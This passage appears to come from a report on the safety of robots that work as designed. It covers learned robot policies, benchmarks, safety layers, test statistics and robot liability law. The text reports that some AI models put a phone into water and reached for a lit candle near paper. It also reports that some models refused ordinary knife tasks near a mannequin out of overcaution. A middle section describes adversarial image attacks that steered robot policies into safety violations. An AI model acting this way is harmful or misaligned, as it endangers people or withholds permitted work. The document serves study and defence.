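Koopman (2024) reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. The wrong classification was a performance insufficiency. The map error is harder to categorise, but it was closer to a malfunction if the map was supposed to show the edge of the lane correctly. The rules also contained a specification failure, because they allowed the car to move a twentieth of a second after stopping, before anyone had established where the person was. All 950 copies of the software had the same rules. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could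 recur every 10 million to 100 million miles.

Developers of automated cars call the stopped state that a car should reach after a problem a "minimal risk condition". Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that the term only means a stable stop, and that the risk need not be minimal. He argues that the Cruise car should have waited for its remote assistants. They were connected within five seconds and could see and hear that the car had hit someone, but by then it was already pulling over. He suggests that Cruise may have designed the car to pull over because people in San Francisco had sharply criticised the company for cars that stopped and blocked the street.

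On a motorway, the danger from other traffic while the car waits might outweigh the chance that someone is under it. On a city street with a 25 mph limit, a ten-second delay would have done very little harm. Cruise later changed its software and reported that, with the new version, the car would have stayed where it was.

When a robot's stop routine includes other movements, its designers must choose which ones should happen automatically. The G1's fallback controller steadies the legs and also moves the arms to a default position. It must steady the legs immediately or the robot would fall, but in many postures it could leave the arms where they are until someone has checked that nobody is in the way. If the designers separate the two actions, they can make steadying the legs automatic and require a person's confirmation before the arms move.

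## Specifying safe behaviour for robots that learn their tasks

A scripted robot kicks a child who steps into its path because nothing in its routine depends on where people are. Many newer robots choose each movement based on what their cameras show, so they can change course when a child appears. But they do so only if something in their training or instructions leads them to, and engineers can fail to account for children there as easily as in a script.

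### From camera images to movement

Many of these robots run a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movement. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, write it as:

a_t = VLA(o_t, l)

Here o_t is what the robot's cameras and other sensors register at time t, l is the instruction, and a_t is the next action.

If someone tells a robot arm to put a cup in a basket, the network converts the camera picture and the words into numbers, combines them, and produces a small movement, such as two centimetres to the left with the gripper closed. A controller turns this into commands for the joint motors. The arm moves, the cameras take a new picture, and the cycle repeats until the cup is in the basket. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) explains that each new picture can change the next action without changing the network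 itself, which engineers adjust in training.

Some systems divide the work between two networks. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a reasoning model observes the room and plans the steps, and a vision-language-action (VLA) model carries them out.

The formula has no separate term for people. If a child walks into view, the picture changes, and the robot's action may change too. Whether the robot stops depends on millions or billions of numbers inside the network, which nobody writes by hand.

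### Where the specification is now

The requirements for a robot that learns its tasks are spread across its training examples, its training rewards, the instruction it receives and any written rules. The robot can follow each of these correctly and still hurt someone.

Engineers usually collect training examples by steering a robot through a task many times, then adjust the network until it produces similar movements. Suppose a show company trained a humanoid on 500 recordings of a spinning kick, all made on an empty stage. The robot might learn to kick well from many starting positions, but no recording would show it stopping for a child. If a child then leaned in, the robot could hit them while faithfully reproducing its examples.

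A reward is a score that the training software gives each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the reward counts only success, a robot that slams a bottle onto a shelf scores as well as one that sets it down gently. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested two policies (networks that choose a robot's actions) trained with rewards. The better one completed 97% of its simulated tabletop tasks, but in a fifth of all attempts it completed the task while breaking a safety limit, for instance by pressing too hard on the furniture.

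Engineers can also derive the reward from people's reactions instead of defining safety in a formula, but the result depends on how they collect those reactions. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had people in virtual reality judge how a robot moved around them. Some gave feedback when the system prompted them and others whenever they chose, and the volunteered feedback reflected more accurately how safe people had felt. However, people's sense of safety is a weak guide to the actual danger. The workers at the Michigan die-casting plant in 1984 would probably have rated the area behind the robot as safe, although the robot crushed their colleague there.

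An instruction can leave out the one fact that matters. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, told a real robot arm to put a phone in a bowl that contained water. Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose AI model from Anthropic, was controlling the arm and put the phone in the water. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did the same, and also went along with an instruction to put a lit candle in a box of paper balls, at least as far as reaching for the candle. (The phone was a dummy and the candle electric.)

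Written rules have gaps too. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's reasoning model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume by itself once the area is clear. The driverless forklift in Washington State followed a similar rule. If a worker crouched behind the humanoid's workbench to pick up a screw, the cameras might show a clear area, and the robot could start moving again as the worker stood up. Requiring someone to check the area and press a reset button before the robot restarts would prevent this.

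### Robots that succeed unsafely

Fan and colleagues' results suggest that unsafe success is common. They tested 24 policies on existing simulated tasks, with 18 policies tested at a tabletop, nine in a kitchen and three of these in both. For each attempt, they recorded whether the robot succeeded and whether it stayed within limits that included 200 newtons of contact force, 15 degrees of tilt for a carried object and 5 millimetres of movement for any object it was supposed to leave alone.

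Fifteen of the tabletop policies succeeded in more than 90% of attempts but broke at least one limit in 18% to 28% of attempts. In the kitchen, each policy broke a limit in 38% to 56% of its successful attempts. The policy that succeeded most often in the kitchen, at 82%, ranked sixth out of nine for safety.

These percentages don't predict injuries, because the simulations contained no people and some of the limits are so strict that nudging a salt shaker by 6 millimetres counts as unsafe. But they do show that a success score is a poor guide to how a robot reaches its goal. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every policy broke a limit each time it succeeded. Fan and colleagues think that in such cases the task may need changing rather than the policy.

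The researchers also used their measurements to retrain one policy. They gave it 607 pairs of successful attempts, each with one safe and one unsafe attempt from the same starting position, and trained it to prefer the safe one. The share of safe attempts rose from 85.0% to 90.8% on average over three training runs, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. So engineers can add a missing requirement to a robot's training if they have thought of it and can measure it.

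### What happens when someone tampers with the images

Huang and colleagues studied whether an attacker could make a robot policy dangerous by altering its camera images slightly. They based their definition of danger on ISO/TS 15066 and sorted violations into three levels:

- Critical: the robot brings a hazardous tool, such as a knife, too close to a person.
- Dangerous: the arm or an object moves too fast.
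- Risky: the robot touches something on a list of forbidden objects.

The researchers built nine scenarios, collected more than 2,400 sequences of video and robot actions, and attacked two policies, ACT and BAKU. A separate program calculated changes to each image that would gradually lead the robot's movements to a safety violation. The attacks succeeded in 52% of critical cases, 67% of dangerous ones and 50% of risky ones.

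These figures come from disturbances that the researchers calculated to cause harm, so they don't measure how often robots endanger people in normal use. Glare or a dirty lens would rarely have the same effect. The researchers also consider most actions of such robots safe under their definition. The attacks matter here because the instructions were harmless and no part of the robot was broken. If a robot's only protection is its policy, nothing prevents a dangerous movement that the policy produces.

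### From quizzes about danger to robots that stop

Google DeepMind developed a series of tests called ASIMOV to measure whether AI models can recognise physical danger. The original version, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), included questions based on hospital injury records. Two models of the time scored about 90% on those questions, but both are now long out of date.

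*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues) extends the tests to check, for example, whether models understand that a box may be too heavy to lift or that nobody should hand a child a hot cup of coffee. The extended version, ASIMOV-2.0, covers injuries, the physical limits of a particular robot, and dangers that develop in a video. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, summarises three weaknesses that the tests revealed. Models did better with text than with video or actions, none reasoned adequately about the limits of a specific robot body, and the smaller models that fit on a robot scored lower than large ones in data centres.

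The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026 and is closer to a robot's actual work. It tests whether the reasoning model refuses to pass unsafe steps to the VLA, can predict whether a task is possible, and calls for a person when it is unsure. Hansen and Xu report that the reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, is significantly better than its predecessor at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby.

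Timing is still a weakness. In a test of locating the exact moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, the model was off by 0.96 seconds on average. A person walks about 1.5 metres in that time. The test wasn't about detecting people, so the result is only a hint of how late a stop might come, but it is a reason to measure the delay before relying on the model to halt a robot.

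Google DeepMind has since released a newer VLA. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as an advance in safety, dexterity and reliability. The July results can't confirm this because they concern the reasoning model, which is a different part of the system.

### Hazards that the instruction leaves out

People seldom mention hazards when they ask a robot to do something. Someone who wants a cup moved won't usually tell the robot to avoid the laptop. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points out that software designed to block dangerous instructions does little good in such cases, because the instruction is harmless and the robot must handle the hazard while still finishing the job.

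Zhu and colleagues ran one of the newest and broadest tests of this, with general-purpose models released in September 2026. The models controlled a simulated robot arm in 92 tasks, which each model attempted three times, and a real arm in 13 tasks. In 21 of the simulated tasks, an ordinary instruction involved a hazard that nobody mentioned, like a forearm between a knife and the plate where it belonged. In another 15, something unexpected happened partway through, such as a cat jumping into a laundry basket as the robot was about to put a dumbbell in it.

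The researchers then repeated the tests with 13 written safety rules and three automatic checks, which they call gates. The first gate checks the task, the second checks each proposed action, and the third runs just before the robot opens its gripper or pours. The table gives the percentage of simulated attempts that were harmful, without and with the rules and gates.

| Model | All 92 tasks | Unmentioned hazard | Unexpected event |
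|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 → 0 | 32 → 0 | 2 → 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18 → 1 | 52 → 6 | 9 → 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9 → 6 | 22 → 10 | 18 → 20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61 → 13 | 71 → 14 | 78 → 18 |

"Harmful" includes near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand without dropping it, so the rate of actual injury or damage would be lower. Even so, the models that did well overall often failed to plan around a hazard in plain view, though they did better when something suddenly changed.

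The improvement is large, but the rules closely match the test. They mention heating appliances, infants, medicine limits and allergies, and the test tasks include metal in a microwave, a plastic bag in a crib, a second sleeping pill and a child with a peanut allergy. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score therefore shows that it can apply rules about listed hazards, but is much weaker evidence about unlisted ones. Zhu and colleagues also added the rules and the gates at the same time, so the scores don't show how much each contributed. Their records suggest that the rules produced much of the improvement, since the task gate blocked only about half of the unsafe requests and the two strongest OpenAI models refused the rest themselves.

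On the real arm, four of the five models caused no harm in 13 attempts each once they had the rules and gates. With so few attempts, a model's true rate of harm could still be as high as about 21%. These four models also avoided harm partly by not completing tasks. With or without the rules, they never managed to move a cleaver around a mannequin's hand or pass it a small knife, but they started at once when the researchers replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip. The researchers suspect that the models' built-in safety rules make them overcautious near people. This caution prevents injuries, but a robot that refuses every task near a person is of little use as a co-worker.

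### A simpler layer that can overrule the policy

Engineers usually put a separate piece of software, called a safety layer, between the learned policy and the motors. It checks each movement the policy outputs, then allows, slows or blocks it. The layer might enforce a maximum speed, a zone that the arm may not enter, or a minimum distance from people. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* recommends combining its vision-language-action (VLA) model with such safety-critical controllers, which avoid collisions and moderate force. Engineers can specify exactly what the layer must do, so they can test it much as they test other safety functions.

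One way to build the layer is a control barrier function. Engineers choose a quantity, h, that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The layer then allows only movements that satisfy this condition:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The closer the robot is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach it, and at the limit it may not go any further. A smaller α makes the layer slow the robot down earlier.

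Take an arm that slides along a straight rail towards a person who is standing still, and suppose it must stay at least half a metre away. If d is the distance between them in metres, then h = d − 0.5. The distance shrinks at the arm's speed, v, so the condition becomes:

v ≤ α(d − 0.5)

If α is 2 per second, the arm may approach at up to 1 metre per second from a metre away, but at only 0.2 metres per second from 0.6 metres away. If the policy outputs an approach speed of 0.8 metres per second at 0.6 metres, the layer reduces it to 0.2. At half a metre, the arm must not approach any closer. It may move away at any time.

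If the person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, their speed counts too:

v ≤ α(d − 0.5) − 1.6

The arm now has to stop approaching at 1.3 metres, and at one metre it has to back away at 0.6 metres per second. An arm on a short rail will soon run out of room, and then no software can keep the distance. The simple version also assumes that the arm can change speed instantly, whereas engineers have to allow for a real machine's reaction and braking times, as they do when they place a light curtain.

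### What the layer was told to measure

The mathematics protects the person only if h measures the right thing. Suppose the layer measures distance from the gripper, which is holding a knife that extends 20 cm towards the person. The tip can then come within 30 cm of them while the layer correctly keeps the gripper half a metre away. An engineer can solve this by measuring from the tip, but only if they anticipate that the robot might hold a knife. In Huang and colleagues' definition, the minimum distance applies only when the robot holds a dangerous tool, so someone also has to decide which tools are dangerous, and might list welding torches but forget a pan of hot oil.

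Zhu and colleagues make the same point about barrier functions in general, which address only hazards that engineers can describe in advance as limits on the robot's state. For example, an arm can follow a collision-free path and still drop a phone in water. A safety layer that keeps the robot away from people also relies on sensors to locate them, so it can fail when the sensors miss someone.

Some limits require less foresight. A low cap on speed and force that always applies will soften a blow to anyone, including a person the sensors missed or a child nobody expected, though it makes a knife the robot is holding only a little less dangerous.

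Engineers can try to give the layer some understanding of the scene. *ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a network to judge how safe a robot's situation is, but the training relies on a written list of criteria for indoor robots. Zhu and colleagues' gates check camera images against their 13 rules. Each check takes about 1.5 to 2 seconds, in which a person can walk 2.4 to 3.2 metres, and the gates don't monitor most of a long movement. They may stop a robot from setting off with a knife towards someone's hand, but they are too slow to protect a hand that suddenly appears in its path.

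### Can understanding replace a specification?

Supporters of general-purpose models argue that no list of rules could be long enough. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report from Google DeepMind, describes the commonsense constraints on robots in places made for people as "innumerable". A model that has learned from large amounts of text and images may already have the relevant knowledge, even if nobody has written a rule about, for example, cats in laundry baskets.

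The tests support this view. Without any of the extra rules, GPT-6 Astra caused harm in only one of 45 simulated attempts in which a hand, a pet or something else unexpected got in the way, whereas a scripted arm would have continued its task in all 45.

Sceptics answer that engineers can't assure behaviour they can't specify, because a tester can't judge what a robot did without knowing what it should have done. *ARC* defends a narrower version of this claim. A good score on ASIMOV-Agentic shows how a model behaves under test conditions, but it doesn't certify the whole robot or establish what the robot may do at a particular site.

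A model may also pass a written test about danger and still cause harm when it controls a robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) summarises an experiment in which seven leading models received harmful instructions for a simulated robot. They refused 73% of the instructions when they answered in text, 25% when they wrote a program for the robot, and only 18% to 19% when they commanded its movements directly.

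There has also been very little testing by the standards of safety engineering. GPT-6 Astra's 276 harmless attempts took about four minutes each, or about 19 hours in total, whereas PL d implies millions of hours between dangerous failures. In *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), which sets out its model's limits, Google DeepMind tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including where "a malfunction could reasonably foreseeably lead to death, personal injury, or property damage". The wording mentions only malfunctions, although a model that works as designed can also lead to injury.

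The sceptics are right that a robot's understanding can't yet be the main thing that keeps people safe, but it is still worth including because it can catch hazards that a simple layer can't represent, such as a lit candle next to paper. As with learned person detectors, the model should be allowed to make the robot more cautious but never less. At a robot show, such a model might detect a child leaning over the rope and stop the robot from kicking, but the venue would still need a barrier for the times when it failed to do so.

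## Testing, approving and answering for a robot that works as designed

Before a robot enters service, someone has to decide whether the residual risk is acceptable, usually based on test results. Most tests show only whether the robot meets its specification, so they are little help when the specification itself is unsafe.

### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether a robot meets its specification, while validation checks whether meeting that specification is enough for the robot to do its job without hurting people.

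To verify the show robot in the park example, a tester could run the script 50 times, compare the joint positions with the stored ones and time the emergency stop. A robot that passes these tests will still kick a child who crosses the rope, and the kick would count as a pass because the leg went where the script sent it. The driverless forklift in Washington State and Uber's one-second pause would have passed for the same reason.

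A robot can also pass its tests more easily when its specification is sparse. If the specification contains no rule about people, testers have nothing to check on that point, and a perfect score may only mean that little was required.

Verification is still necessary, both to find malfunctions and to check the requirement that each protective measure adds. Once the park decides that the robot must pause before the kick, for example, someone has to confirm that it does.

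Validation requires comparing the specification with the place where the robot will work. The park could run the routine for a week with slow gestures instead of punches and kicks, and count how often children cross the rope. That would test the assumption that spectators stay behind the rope, which no test of the robot alone can do.

### What an assessor should ask to see

| Evidence | Questions to ask about it |
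|---|---|
| A list that traces each hazard to a protective measure | Does it include hazards without a fault, such as a child within reach of a working robot? Which measures are only warnings? |
| Measured stopping times | Did testers stop the robot at the worst moments of its routine, on the real floor, and use the longest time? |
| Measured contact forces | Did they measure the parts of the body that the robot could hit, at the height of the people who will be there? |
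| Trials with unexpected people | Who chose the cases, and did any of them surprise the designers? |
| A statement of the residual risk | Who could still get hurt, how badly and how often, and who accepted that? |
| A record of changes | Has anyone altered the script, the software, the floor or the position of the barrier since the tests? |

Testers should use dummies in trials wherever the robot could hit someone hard. The awkward cases matter most, such as a parent who follows a child under the rope or someone already inside when the robot starts. If the people who wrote the rules also choose the cases, they will tend to test situations they had already thought of.

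To act on a residual risk, the venue needs a specific description of it rather than a statement that "residual risks are acceptable". For example, a child who climbs the barrier during a kick may be hit, because the robot cannot stop until its foot is back on the ground.

Manufacturers who sell in Europe have to produce much of this evidence anyway. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires them to keep a technical file that includes the risk assessment, the measures taken, test reports and, where appropriate, the residual risks. If an autonomous machine's safety depends on sensor data, the file should also describe the system's limitations and how the manufacturer tested it. National authorities can request the file for at least ten years. A venue that hires a robot has no such right, so it should ask for the relevant parts before signing the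 contract.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that a robot has the same chance, p, of causing a dangerous event in every trial. The chance of getting through n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on p, testers look for the value that would produce a clean run only one time in 20:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The same reasoning works for hours of operation. After T hours without a dangerous event, the upper bound on the rate is 3/T per hour, so showing a rate below one in a million hours takes about three million hours without such an event. Running day and night, one robot would need 342 years and 1,000 robots would need 125 days. If a single dangerous event occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

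A software update can also reset the count, unless engineers can show that it doesn't affect the behaviour being tested. A company that updated its robots every month would need about 4,100 of them running constantly to finish the test before the next update.

However long a clean record is, the upper bound allows an average of three events over another period of the same length. If the park puts on 1,800 shows in its first year without an injury, it still can't rule out an average of three injuries a year.

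A year without injuries doesn't show that anything protected the children, either. Suppose a child crosses the rope once in 500 shows and stays within the robot's reach for five seconds. The script lasts 90 seconds and the kick one second. That makes 3.6 crossings a year, each with about a 7% chance of coinciding with the kick. The park should expect 0.24 injuries a year, so it has nearly an 80% chance of a year without any, even though the robot would hit every child in its way.

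### What an argument can add

Engineers can often learn more by measuring each part of the risk separately. Suppose the park adds a sensor that makes the robot pause before the kick if somebody is too close. Testers then push a child-sized dummy into the danger area 300 times, just before the kick, and the robot pauses every time. The upper bound on the sensor's failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. With 0.24 dangerous crossings a year, the park can expect at most 0.0024 injuries a year, or about one in 400 years. The park would need 1,250 years of shows without an injury to demonstrate that rate from shows alone.

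This result depends on its assumptions. If children cross ten times as often as assumed, the risk is ten times as high. If the testers did all 300 trials on one dry afternoon, they learned little about how the robot performs in rain or low sun. The calculation also covers only the hazard the testers considered, so it omits others, such as the robot drifting towards the rope on wet paving.

A written argument of this kind, with evidence for each step, is called a safety case. It should list its assumptions explicitly so that the crew can check them during ordinary shows. Rope crossings, protective stops and operator interventions are much more common than injuries. If the safety case assumed two crossings in the first 1,000 shows and the crew counts 15, the estimate was more than seven times too low. The park can then move the rope or suspend the kick before anyone gets hurt.

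### Who hears about an accident

One crew's records are of little use to the next venue unless somebody passes them on. The legal duties to share such records have gaps that matter for robots that work as designed.

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, manufacturers who have reason to believe that a machine breaches the rules must correct, withdraw or recall it, and must immediately inform the authorities if it presents a risk. A manufacturer that believes the robot worked correctly and the venue made a mistake may conclude that it has nothing to report. EU countries also send the European Commission data on accidents and serious near misses, but only every five years and for types of machine on a special list or that a country thinks might belong there.

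Records inside the machine can also help explain an accident. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, two European trade-union officials, Ståhl and Romani (2026), imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker who steps out from behind some boxes and leaves no record that would show the driver or a safety representative why. The Machinery Regulation partly meets this concern. If a machine has "self-evolving behaviour" and its safety functions depend on software, it must be able to record data about its safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. But the stated purpose is to let authorities check that the machine complies, and the rule does not give the driver access to the data.

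In the United States, employers must report a work-related death to OSHA within eight hours, and a work-related amputation, loss of an eye or hospital stay within 24 hours. This requirement does not cover injured spectators. Makers and sellers of consumer products must report defects that could create a substantial hazard to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, but it is unclear whether a humanoid that a company hires out for shows is a consumer product.

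The rules for automated cars are stricter. Companies must report certain crashes to the federal road safety agency even if nothing malfunctioned. Cruise's first reports on the San Francisco accident omitted that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

China has no equivalent for robot shows. Luo Sikai, a lawyer at a Fujian firm whom Yicai interviewed about the Xiangyang accident, points out that after a road accident the police issue a document dividing responsibility. After a robot accident there is often no trusted third party to do this, so the victim has to go to court. An employee of one insurer told Yicai that the company negotiates robot policies case by case because fault and losses are hard to determine. Luo adds that insurers have almost no past claims from which to calculate premiums, and that manufacturers may not want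 to share their data. A public register of accidents and near misses would help both insurers and venues.

### Which rules would cover a public show?

| Rule | Status | Would it cover a public robot show? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance | Committee draft in June 2026 | No, only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public |
| Revised ISO 13482, for service robots | Final draft awaiting approval in June 2026 | Probably the robot, but the standard is voluntary |
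| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Probably the robot's design, but not how the venue runs the show |
| US workplace safety rules | In force | The crew, but not the audience |
| Chinese rules for robot shows | A pilot scheme in part of Beijing | Only shows in the pilot scheme |

ISO 25785-1 would be the first ISO safety standard for industrial robots that have to balance. According to the proposal for it, which the British trade association MTA circulated in 2025, the standard for driverless trucks excludes such robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves about, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites.

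The new standard will fill that gap only for workplaces. According to ISO, it also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are controlled by an operator alone. The standard would cover a G1 running a script in a closed warehouse, but not the same robot in a shopping centre. A separate ISO draft for other industrial mobile robots is also limited to workplaces.

For robots used in other places, ISO refers readers to ISO 13482. The version in force dates from 2014 and deals with personal care robots. ISO describes the revision as covering service robots in personal and commercial use, including the conditions for physical contact with people. DIN's *Robotics* (2025) says the revision is for robots that provide services outside industry, and entertaining a crowd is arguably such a service. iTeh's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* lists the revision as registered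 for final approval in July 2025, but it was still unpublished in June 2026.

A third project, ISO 25874, is meant to set common requirements for industrial and service robots, with service robots defined as usable by people of "any age or ability". It was a working draft in June 2026, and it excludes robots that ISO 10218 or ISO 13482 already covers. ISO says the committee responsible for all these drafts next meets in April 2027.

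### What European law would require of a show robot

The Machinery Regulation is binding, unlike the ISO standards. It applies from 20 January 2027, though some guides still give the original date of 14 January, which the EU has since corrected. Cyprus's labour inspectorate was using the old date in October, according to ΚΥΠΕ's *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* (2026).

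The European Union excludes "specific equipment for use in fairgrounds or amusement parks" from the Regulation. A general-purpose humanoid that a park hires is probably not such equipment, so the Regulation should apply to it. A robot built specially for amusement parks might be exempt.

Several requirements would be relevant to the accidents in China. After a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. If the rental company was right that its robot in Linyi could not interrupt its routine, the robot would probably not have met this requirement. Emergency stops must back up other safeguards, not replace them, so an operator with a stop button is unlikely to be enough protection at a show. The operator must be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give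 a warning before it starts.

An autonomous mobile machine must work inside an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles around it, or do both, depending on the risk assessment. The Regulation defines such machines as ones that ensure their own safety functions without an operator's constant involvement, so a manufacturer might argue that a show robot is exempt. The operator would then have to provide the protection, and under another provision, designers are to avoid giving operators tasks that need long periods of concentration.

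Most of these duties fall on the manufacturer. The Regulation leaves countries free to set their own rules for protecting people while a machine is in use. It requires "adequate measures" to protect people during demonstrations at trade fairs and similar events, but doesn't specify a distance or mention barriers.

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but they need an independent assessor if a safety function uses machine learning with self-evolving behaviour, because learned safety functions are new and hard to test. A robot that learns to stop for people may therefore face more outside scrutiny than one that can't detect people at all, even though the second robot could kick a child because nobody gave it a rule about people.

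EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that, under an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, the technical requirements of the EU's AI Act will not apply directly to machinery. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Until then, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act. Ståhl and Romani object that this leaves workers' safeguards uncertain for two years, and that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

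Their concern is reasonable for machines whose brakes depend on AI, but the general safety requirements still apply. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base risk assessments on current technical standards in the meantime, and to consider the state of science and technology if they want to avoid liability. The change makes almost no difference for a scripted robot, because the duty to consider a child who crosses a rope comes from the ordinary rules on foreseeable misuse.

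### Rules in the United States and China

OSHA has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on its rules for guarding machines and locking out power, and on employers' general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards. At a robot show, these rules protect the operator and the attendant. An injured spectator would have to rely mainly on state law and sue the venue for negligence or the maker over a defective product.

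In China, Zhou Di, the engineer who told Yicai that shows need hard barriers, says that public performances lack workable rules. He wants the authorities to turn existing safety standards into detailed instructions for shows. That may take time, because the authorities for culture and tourism, industry, and market regulation share responsibility. Meanwhile, the robot rental trade is growing quickly. Yicai cites a business database that listed 153,000 companies connected with it in April 2026.

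### Why "it worked as designed" is seldom a defence

US product liability law varies by state, but courts generally distinguish three kinds of defect. The definitions below follow the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement, which many courts use.

| Defect | What the injured person has to show | Example from a robot show |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | The product departed from its intended design | A badly fitted joint lets the leg swing beyond its programmed path |
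| Design defect | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and without it the product is not reasonably safe | Nobody can interrupt the routine, although a pause before each kick would have been easy to add |
| Failure to warn | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and without them the product is not reasonably safe | The manual doesn't say how far away spectators must stand |

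That a robot worked as designed is a good defence against a claim of a manufacturing defect, but not against a claim of defective design or inadequate warning. In a design case it may even help the injured person, because it confirms that the danger came from the design and exists in every copy. The maker can still argue that no reasonable alternative existed or that nobody could have foreseen the use. Some states instead test whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

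These categories only roughly match the engineering ones. An engineer calls a coding error present in every copy a malfunction, but a court may well treat it as a design defect.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets a single test for defects in products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, and the injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. If the maker is outside the EU, as Unitree is, the importer is also liable.

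The injured person still has to prove the defect, and here a malfunction has an advantage. If an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage in ordinary circumstances, the court presumes that the product was defective. The family of a child kicked by a robot that followed its script correctly could not easily use that presumption, but the Directive offers them other ways to make their case:

- If they show that the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such an injury, the court presumes a defect. The rule that nothing may prevent a stop is an obvious candidate.
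- If they present a plausible claim, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the script and the logs. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes a defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and they show that a defect is likely, the court must presume one.

The maker may rebut any of these presumptions. It also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. After the accidents in Xiangyang and Linyi, a maker could hardly use this defence if its humanoid kicked a child.

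A show company that writes its own kicking routine may also become liable as a manufacturer. Under the Directive, software is a product, and anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. A new routine could be a substantial modification if the original maker did not foresee it and it creates a new hazard. Courts have yet to decide a case like this.

### Venue, operator or maker?

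Luo, the Chinese lawyer, told Yicai that the company whose employee operated the robot in the Xiangyang case would be directly liable, because employers answer for harm their staff cause at work. He said the science museum had a duty to keep visitors safe as the manager of a public place, so it would have supplementary liability, meaning it may have to pay some of the compensation and can then recover the money from the operating company. The brand would owe nothing unless there was evidence of a quality defect in the robot.

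That exception may be wider than it sounds, because China's Product Quality Law defines a defect partly as an unreasonable danger to people. The family could argue that a humanoid is defective if it can't stop a kick partway through, even if every part works properly. They would still need evidence, most of which the maker holds.

Makers have a serious argument for leaving the responsibility with users. A company that sells a general-purpose humanoid doesn't know whether the buyer will use it in a laboratory or beside a playground, and it can't see the crowd or put up a fence. If it tells buyers to keep people away and a venue lets children stand next to the stage, the venue ignored the instruction and could easily have prevented the injury. Holding the maker responsible for every such choice might also lead it to lock functions that careful users need.

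The reply based on foreseeable misuse starts from the fact that the child never received the instructions. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to design machines to prevent such misuse where it would create a risk, and to follow the usual order of protective measures, in which warnings come last. Similarly, US courts that follow the 1998 restatement generally do not accept a warning in place of a safer design that was reasonably available.

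Under European Union law, a maker also remains fully liable to the injured person when a defect and a venue's carelessness together cause an injury, although it may be able to recover some of the money from the venue. Carelessness by the injured person can reduce the compensation, but a court is unlikely to expect much caution from a five-year-old.

Criminal law can lead to a different result, because prosecutors look for a person who did something wrong. After the crash in Tempe, a county attorney found no basis for charging Uber criminally, but the operator in the driver's seat later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Ståhl and Romani argue that responsibility for new risks at work should rest with those who design, make and deploy the technology, not with workers. The Tempe operator neglected her task, but she had no say in how Uber programmed the car.

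The makers' argument is strongest when the misuse was hard to predict or a venue deliberately disabled a safeguard. It is weak when the instruction was vague, as with Unitree's instruction to keep a "sufficient" distance from the G1. A maker that wants venues to take responsibility could state the distance in metres, publish the robot's longest stopping time, and limit its force and range of movement by default. If a venue then removed the limits and let children stand inside the stated distance, the maker would have a much better case.
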